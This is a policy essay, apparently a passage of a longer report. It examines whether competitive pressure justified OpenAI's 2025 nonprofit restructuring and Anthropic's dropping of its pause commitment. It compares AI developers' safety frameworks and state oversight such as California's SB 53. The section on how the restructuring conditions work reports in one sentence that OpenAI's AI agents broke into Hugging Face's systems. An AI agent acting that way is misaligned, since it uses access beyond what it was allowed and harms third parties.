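The Barnes trustees had to convince a judge that their gallery could not survive on its founder's terms. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also began as a charity and said that its structure could not attract enough money. It negotiated its October 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, without having to prove that claim in court.

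### The original promises

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI (2024) later described its original goal as advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, one of the founders. At the time, it thought progress would depend more on researchers' ideas than on enormous computers.

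By 2019 OpenAI had changed its mind. It estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. To raise money from investors, it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn profits only up to a cap, and the nonprofit would get the rest. For example, an investor that put in $10 million with a tenfold cap could keep at most $100 million. If its share of the profits came to $300 million, the nonprofit would get the other $200 million.

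The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI, and Microsoft, a major investor, had no rights to that technology. OpenAI promised in its charter, a published statement of principles, to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first.

### What OpenAI said it needed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The new company would issue ordinary shares and run the business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

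OpenAI gave competition as one reason for restructuring. It thought the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI showed how much it would have to spend to continue its mission. It wrote that investors were willing to help, but at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

Outsiders could check some of this against rivals' public spending and OpenAI's own commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing under its October 2025 deal with Microsoft. By May 2026 it had $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures show how much OpenAI intended to spend, but not whether a smaller programme would have prevented it from achieving its mission.

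It was harder to check whether investors would have accepted the old terms. In its post, OpenAI named no investor that had refused them and did not say how much money it could raise without changing them. Microsoft had invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so the unusual structure had not kept them away. That evidence does not settle the question either, because an investor might accept capped returns on a $1 billion stake but not on a $30 billion one, or might have paid a high price because it expected OpenAI to remove the caps.

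The post gave a different kind of reason for ending the nonprofit's control. Under the existing structure, it said, the board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business. These are arguments that another arrangement would be more convenient, but they do not show that nonprofit control prevented OpenAI from raising money.

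### What the attorneys general negotiated

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

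On 5 May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on profits. The two offices negotiated the details over the next few months and agreed in late October not to object.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware announcement impose much the same conditions:

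- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only that mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
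- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must also stay off the company's board.
- The company must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission.

The nonprofit received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. The nonprofit also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

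Neither document contains a finding that OpenAI needed to restructure to raise money or keep up with its rivals. Jennings's stated aims were to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure that the nonprofit got a fair deal. The announcement does not report what Moelis concluded, and describes the process as "a long and intensive negotiation". California's memorandum states that Bonta relied "solely" on information that OpenAI provided and asserted was accurate. It also mentions the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI would bring to California and the company's promise to keep its headquarters there, but these have little to do with whether a charity needs to change its structure.

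The claim about competition appears in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from the office of Delaware senator Chris Coons. The statement praised the deal for giving the company "the flexibility it needs to compete", but Coons had not investigated whether the company needed that flexibility.

Negotiation probably protected the public better than a quick approval would have, since OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It also produced evidence that OpenAI had not needed to end that control, because the company completed the restructuring with the nonprofit still choosing the directors. American Airlines had similarly asked its pilots for more than its business plan required. The attorneys general did not test in the same way whether investors would have accepted caps on their profits.

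### What the nonprofit gave up

Former employees were among the first critics. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the December 2024 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would leave the business free to become a "normal company". In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to support Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

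In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, called the final deal a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The table draws on the statement's comparison of the three structures.

| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
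| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |

Whether the nonprofit gained by giup the caps for a 26% stake depends on how much profit OpenAI eventually pays out. OpenAI has not published the caps, so this example assumes that the old rules gave the nonprofit 2% of the first $1 trillion in profits and everything after that. If the company pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $130 billion under the new rules, compared with $10 billion under the old ones. If it pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of about $4 trillion. The warrant would reduce that loss, by an amount that nobody outside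 the negotiations can calculate. The nonprofit is therefore better off unless OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

The coalition also doubted that the nonprofit would use its power. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

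OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the company and the public were "better for" the changes negotiated to the plan, and that the new structure would let OpenAI keep advancing AI while making sure the progress served everyone.

Some evidence is now available on how the conditions work in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted court testimony by Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. This partly answers Weissman. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and it is not publicly known whether the committee took part in the decisions that led to this. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no sign that it had its own staff. By September, less than two months before the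 deadline, OpenAI had also not named the second director who would serve only the nonprofit.

### Musk's lawsuit

A 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have produced findings on whether the restructuring was necessary, which the attorneys general did not make. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024, after dropping an earlier suit in state court, he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California. California's attorney general declined to join the case.

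According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two others. The first, breach of charitable trust, alleged that OpenAI had accepted donations for a nonprofit and then used them to build a business. The second alleged that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk wanted the court to remove both men, undo the for-profit structure, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

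OpenAI answered that it had never accepted any such trust. One of its lawyers, Sarah Eddy, said the donations came without conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", Michigan Public (2026) reported. If this defence succeeded, the need for capital would be irrelevant, because OpenAI would have broken no promise. But OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race, according to The Decoder (2026).

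Each side attacked the other's motives. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of looting a charity. OpenAI said Musk had quit after failing to gain control, had never given the $1 billion he promised, and now wanted to hurt a competitor of xAI, his own AI company. During the three-week trial, the court saw hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so none of the above decided the case. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach.

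The dispute about timing was over when OpenAI had abandoned its promise. The Daily Journal explained that Musk dated the breach, or at least his knowledge of it, to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. A time limit on lawsuits can benefit a charity that changes gradually, because a donor who puts up with the early steps may be too late to challenge the later ones. But investors and employees had by then spent years relying on the new structure, and protecting that kind of reliance is part of the reason for having a time limit.

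Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and complained that the trial court had ruled on a "calendar technicality". Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult. The appeal would address whether the lawsuit was late. Even if Musk wins, another court would probably still have to decide whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust and whether its need for money was a good enough reason.

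### How the claim would fare under charity law

If OpenAI had instead asked a judge to approve the change, as the Barnes trustees did, the rules on deviation and cy pres might not have applied directly, because OpenAI is a nonprofit corporation rather than a trust. Those rules are still the closest thing charity law has to a test of OpenAI's claim.

The December 2024 plan would have been hard to defend because a nonprofit that funded health care and education instead of overseeing AGI would, in practice, have had a different purpose. Cy pres would require OpenAI to show that its original purpose had become something like impossible or impracticable, and a charity that controls one of the world's leading AI developers could hardly show that about overseeing AI. The final deal kept the purpose and changed the means, so the more lenient rules on deviation would fit it better.

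OpenAI's best evidence is that its founders expected in 2015 to rely on donations and clever ideas, and that almost nobody foresaw the leading developers spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument is weaker for the profit caps, because OpenAI designed them in 2019 for a project it already expected to be expensive. OpenAI could reply that $10 billion turned out to be a small fraction of the cost.

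OpenAI would also have to show that the change furthered its purpose, and the main difficulty is establishing what that purpose is. Its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its charter accepts that another developer might build AGI first. If OpenAI's purpose were to build AGI itself, it would fail if it could not afford enough computers. But falling behind another developer would not defeat the stated mission, and might even oblige OpenAI to help that developer. To rely on competition, OpenAI would need evidence that the rivals likely to overtake it were less careful or less willing to share the benefits. In its 2024 post, OpenAI offered no such evidence and praised their "vigorous innovation on safety".

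According to the same post, OpenAI's progress helped create the competition. Its hardship is therefore partly self-created, like that of the Detroit newspaper that had helped start a price war. OpenAI also chose its spending commitments. But the Barnes case suggests that a court might overlook this.

Under the stricter test that Pennsylvania applied to the Barnes, OpenAI would have had to prove it had chosen the least drastic change. An obvious alternative to abolishing the caps was to raise them for new investors. Ordinary shares may well have been easier to sell, especially if OpenAI wanted to list them on a stock exchange. But a judge as careful as Ott was with the Barnes trustees would have asked OpenAI how much money it could raise with higher caps.

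## Anthropic and OpenAI: safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI could not complete its restructuring until two attorneys general agreed not to object. No outsider has a similar say over OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety framework, the published policy on how an AI developer tests for severe risks and guards against them. Both companies have written rules on how their rivals' conduct affects their safeguards. OpenAI's rules require it to leave its safeguards as they are if it cannot establish what a rival is doing, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay a model do not apply in that situation.

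### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to prevent catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). The policy linked each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It also included a pause commitment, which required Anthropic to stop training or hold back the release if it was about to build a model for which it did not have the right safeguards, until it had them.

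Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to other developers' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic would first consult governments, and would make its case in public as far as it could. A competitor that merely sold a powerful model with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

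### A wider exception

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. Version 2 kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more room to respond to ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

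Anthropic justified this exception by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to the risk from other developers' existing models. If a rival's unprotected model can already help someone build a biological weapon, a second unprotected model may make little difference. The exception resembled the meeting-competition defence, but that defence only lets a seller match its rival's price, while version 2 did not require Anthropic's safeguards to stay as strong as the rival's.

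The exception still depended on what a particular developer had done or was about to do, and otherwise the commitment stood. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, described that commitment as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic said it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

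### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Nine months later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the removal to a collective action problem, in which no developer can keep the world safe by its own restraint. Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone would let less careful companies set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

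In its announcement, Anthropic gave three more reasons. One was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported did not settle the question, and stronger models are available before such trials finish.

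This uncertainty made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it did not stop Anthropic from acting. Version 2.2 required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place on this basis in May 2025.

Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly and begun to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. It had hoped they would see the dangers by the time it needed their help. It did credit some governments for requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

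Anthropic's last reason was that higher security is costly and difficult. The research organisation RAND ranks protection against the theft of AI models on a five-step scale. Anthropic quoted RAND's view that the top step, meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

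That is good evidence about the top step. But the industry-wide recommendations in version 3.0 call for roughly the fourth step once AI can automate AI research, and version 2.2 had required at least protection against state attackers at a similar point. Anthropic did not show that it could not reach the fourth step, or that its rivals were the reason.

### An event that had not happened

When Anthropic revised the policy in July, it still wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The argument that rivals made the commitment untenable is therefore a prediction about what those rivals will do.

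A forecast can justify changing a rule. The appeals court in the 1973 car emissions case let the EPA rely on one if the agency could show that its method was reliable. Anthropic's announcement contained little to test. It did not name a rival that it expected to go ahead without safeguards or estimate when this might happen. It named OpenAI and Google DeepMind only as companies that had adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own.

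Anthropic also says it recognised, when it wrote its first policy, that the later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. This admission would weaken the case of a company asking a court to modify a consent decree, because under *Rufo* a party ordinarily cannot rely on a change that it actually anticipated. Anthropic could reply that it had expected governments to help and did not anticipate their failure to do so. But then the main reason for abandoning the commitment would be that failure rather than competition from rivals.

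Anthropic could have taken the less drastic step of keeping the pause commitment and using the exception in version 2 if a careless rival appeared. It would then have had to identify a particular developer and a particular threshold. Because it removed the commitment in advance, it would never have to prove that a rival had forced it not to pause.

Changing the policy early also has advantages. Under contract law, a seller in difficulty must warn the buyer in good time, and Anthropic announced its change before it reached the higher levels. If it had waited, it might have had to rewrite the policy in a hurry, with a valuable model ready to train and a competitor close behind.

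### Whether a lone pause would help

Defenders of version 3.0 include Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic and researchers at GovAI. Their best argument is that a pause by one careful company could make everyone less safe. Whether that happens depends on how much the company's presence changes what its rivals do.

Suppose a careful developer's models create a 1% chance of catastrophe. It has two careless rivals, whose models would create a 5% chance each without the careful developer's safety research. The rivals copy some of that research, which reduces their risk to 4% each and makes the total about 9%. If the careful developer pauses and its research stops, its own 1% disappears but the rivals return to 5% each, which raises the total risk to about 10%.

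But competition from the careful developer might also make its rivals hurry. If this adds one percentage point to each rival's risk, the total risk with all three companies in the race would be 11%, and the pause would reduce it to 10%. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic's case for dropping the commitment depends on the research effect being larger, and its chief executive has acknowledged the effect on rivals' speed.

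*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei conceded that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". To the extent that Anthropic's own lead accelerates the field, its hardship is self-created, like OpenAI's.

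Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of Anthropic, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company induces other developers to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so the better practices don't seem worth the added racing, especially as a company can also set a good example without being in the lead.

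Other critics objected that Anthropic's staff had told people the earlier policy was binding. The objection matters because the company benefited from its reputation for following strict rules. According to Amodei, many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and Anthropic asks them to tell the employers they turned down that this was why. Those recruits gave up other jobs partly because of what Anthropic said it would do. They have no contract to enforce the pause commitment, but they have a fair complaint if the company treated it as firm when hiring them and later decided it could be adjusted.

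The defenders can answer that an unrealistic promise also does damage. If crossing a threshold would stop the company's work indefinitely, its staff have a strong incentive to decide that a model has not crossed it, or to define the safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Honestly retreating from a promise is better than pretending to keep it, but it does not show that the company had to break the promise.

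### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company still listed it as the latest version on a policy page Anthropic updated on 2 December. An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Evidence that triggers the commitment | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
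| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

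These commitments reverse the usual burden of proof. A company normally has to keep its promise when the facts are unclear, but the appendix requires a delay only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors. Rivals keep their plans and internal safeguards mostly secret, so the evidence will often not meet that standard. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

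The commitments also don't cover the situation Anthropic fears most. Suppose five companies are about to build highly capable models. Four have excellent safeguards and the fifth has almost none. Anthropic is not in the lead and cannot show that every competitor is careful, so it has no duty to delay. Because of the fifth company, Anthropic does not have to match the other four, although it must still try to adopt any clearly better safeguard it could afford.

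Anthropic has not promised to carry on in that case. A revision in April 2026 made clear that it may pause even when none of the three situations applies, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It has also set itself extra steps for any decision that relies on marginal risk. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because others would create much of that risk anyway, it must cover four subjects in its regular Risk Report:

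- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or making them more capable
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can ordinarily approve the report, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. These steps would create a record of what Anthropic believed about its rivals at the time, the kind of evidence that *Falls City* made important for sellers. But Anthropic is allowed to remove commercially sensitive details from the public version, and those could easily include details about competitors. The steps also do not require the comparison to favour Anthropic, so it could publish a candid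 account of weak safeguards and still go ahead.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Two of the three commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The definition is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

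Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to making a model nine times larger, a year's improvements at double the pace are equivalent to making it 81 times larger, because the two ninefold gains multiply.

Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define. The new definition did not postpone Anthropic's duties for long, although a company that can redefine what triggers its duties could use that power to postpone them.

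On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the filing's claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

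METR, an outside group, had already examined the question for older models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

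Outsiders cannot check the November decision as thoroughly, because it rests on forecasts. METR said Anthropic's redactions had kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made those redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic thus cites competition as its reason both for weakening the pause commitment and for withholding some of the evidence.

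The November filing probably does not trigger a duty to delay. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Its chief executive wrote the same month that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also has no obvious way to show that every one of them has strong safeguards. The new finding commits Anthropic to some plans that do not depend on rivals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble.

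The finding also strengthens the critics' case against version 3.0. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least protection against theft by state attackers, and Anthropic had promised not to train or release such a model without it. Less than nine months after dropping that promise, Anthropic announced that it had reached a similar threshold. The two thresholds are worded differently, and the old one applied to a particular model rather than to an expected trend. Still, the pause commitment might well have begun to constrain Anthropic within months if the company had kept it.

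### OpenAI's conditions for weakening its safeguards

OpenAI starts from a stricter position than Anthropic. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is the kind of pause commitment that Anthropic dropped.

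Section 4.3 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements because of a rival. Another developer must have developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" this. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area of capability, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
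- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim

These conditions address several of the objections to Anthropic's approach. OpenAI cannot rely on a forecast, because the rival must already have acted. If OpenAI cannot confirm what the rival did, its requirements stay the same. The public would know that OpenAI had used the exception, and would have some evidence to check.

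A company can check some of a rival's safeguards more easily than others. OpenAI can test whether a rival's public model refuses to help with a biological weapon, much as a seller can ask several customers what a competitor charges. But OpenAI cannot see how well the rival protects the model from theft, or whether the rival watches for dangerous users and closes their accounts. A rival whose model answers a dangerous question may still report the person who asked it.

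Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 990 of every 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's block 600. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to block 700, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but 300 attempts would succeed instead of ten. Whether this increases the overall risk depends on what the people behind the additional 290 successful attempts would otherwise have done. If the rival's model is just as capable and easy to obtain, many of them would have used it instead, as the dairy's customers might have bought cartons anyway. If the rival's model is weaker, expensive or available only in one country, OpenAI would be helping people who would otherwise have failed.

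The condition on overall risk is therefore the most important of the three, and it is the one OpenAI judges for itself. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The board-level safety committee that became part of the restructuring deal oversees this process.

Even if each company judges carefully, their decisions could add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose a reckless rival has created a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, and four other developers each weaken their safeguards enough to add 0.2 percentage points. Each can argue that its own change hardly matters, but together they raise the risk to about 2.8%, a 40% increase. Requiring each company to stay more protective than the rival would still allow the others to weaken their safeguards almost to the rival's level.

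OpenAI may also have an easier way to take rivals into account. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes rivals' models and any public evidence about their safeguards. The conditions in section 4.3 apply to lowering the requirements, not to deciding whether a model meets them. If the group concluded that weaker safeguards were sufficient because similar models were already available, OpenAI might never have to announce that it was using the exception.

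In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not set conditions like OpenAI's, leaving unclear how much a rival would have to do, or who would have to prove it, before DeepMind held back its own safeguards.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is better evidence than any of these clauses of what a company can do under competition. It withheld general access to its Mythos-class models until June, although its rivals were selling advanced models. This shows that it could postpone some sales, but not that it could stop development, because a company can keep using a model for its own research while withholding it from customers.

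The company went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment means making a model behave in line with human intentions and values. No accident or security breach had prompted the decision.

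Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Some of those staff came from the teams that build its models, so the change takes people away from model development, which a statement of intent alone would not do.

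Anthropic put off training a more powerful model until it had better safeguards, which is close to what the old commitment would have required. It did this alone, even though it had close competitors. That is strong evidence against any claim that it could not pause at all.

The evidence is weaker on whether Anthropic could have kept the old commitment in full. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are so close together and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it, and a six-month delay would leave it three months behind. A company might be able to withstand a six-week pause but not a year-long one, and because the commitment had no time limit, the length of a pause would depend on how long the safeguards took to build.

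Anthropic also chose the delay itself and could end it at any time. Outsiders can see that training has not started, but they cannot hold the company to a published standard for ending the delay. Under the old policy, Anthropic would at least have had to explain how it had met the safeguard requirements, although it judged its own compliance then too.

Amodei wants governments to impose similar limits on all developers by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This proposal, which resembles the old pause commitment turned into law, fits Anthropic's argument that the problem is one of collective action and makes it less likely that the company was only looking for an excuse. But Anthropic is doing less by itself than Amodei would ask of the industry. Nolan reported that Amodei proposed that developers wait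 perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. Investors would presumably have sold if they had expected the delay to make the company fall behind its rivals. The gain might suggest, but does not prove, that Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment without upsetting them.

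One day's trading can't support that conclusion, because Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and its price was moving sharply without any news of a delay. The stock had risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), while the Nasdaq index rose about 2.3%. Another large rise the next day is hard to attribute to a single announcement.

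Other factors may also have raised Anthropic's share price. In the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 정 (2026) suggested that the safety measures had increased trust in the company, but also that bargain hunters were buying because the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Technology shares generally rose that day, with Alphabet up 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have impressed investors for reasons unrelated to the delay.

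Even if the delay pushed the price up, investors may have liked it because they thought it was short. They might have expected it to make an expensive accident less likely while Anthropic lost few customers. The rise in November is almost no evidence of how they would have reacted to a pause with no end date.

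## Who can demand proof from an AI developer today

Anthropic did not need permission to drop its pause commitment, or to delay its next model nine months later. But several government bodies, and now shareholders, can hold an AI developer to what it says about safety. In the US, they can punish a company that breaks certain pledges or misleads people about them, but they have a much harder time challenging a company that openly weakens a pledge.

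| Who | What would bring a weakened pledge before them | Can they demand documents? | Does pressure from rivals count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | The company breaks its legal framework, fails to explain a change, or misleads the public | Yes | As a reason to change the framework, but not to break it |
| New York's attorney general, from January 2027 | Much the same | Yes | Much the same |
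| European Commission | The company falls short of its duties under the EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not |
| Federal Trade Commission | The company deceives consumers or harms them unfairly | Yes | Not if it deceived them |
| Shareholders | The company misleads investors, or its directors neglect its public purpose | Some, often only once a judge lets the case proceed | Not if it misled them, but probably if the directors weighed it properly |

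### California's duty to explain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people.

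SB 53 gives legal force to a company's framework, which would otherwise be a unilateral policy. If the company breaks it, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law has no exception for competitive pressure. But $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to pay it.

The company can also rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law does not require evidence for the justification or give anyone the power to reject it.

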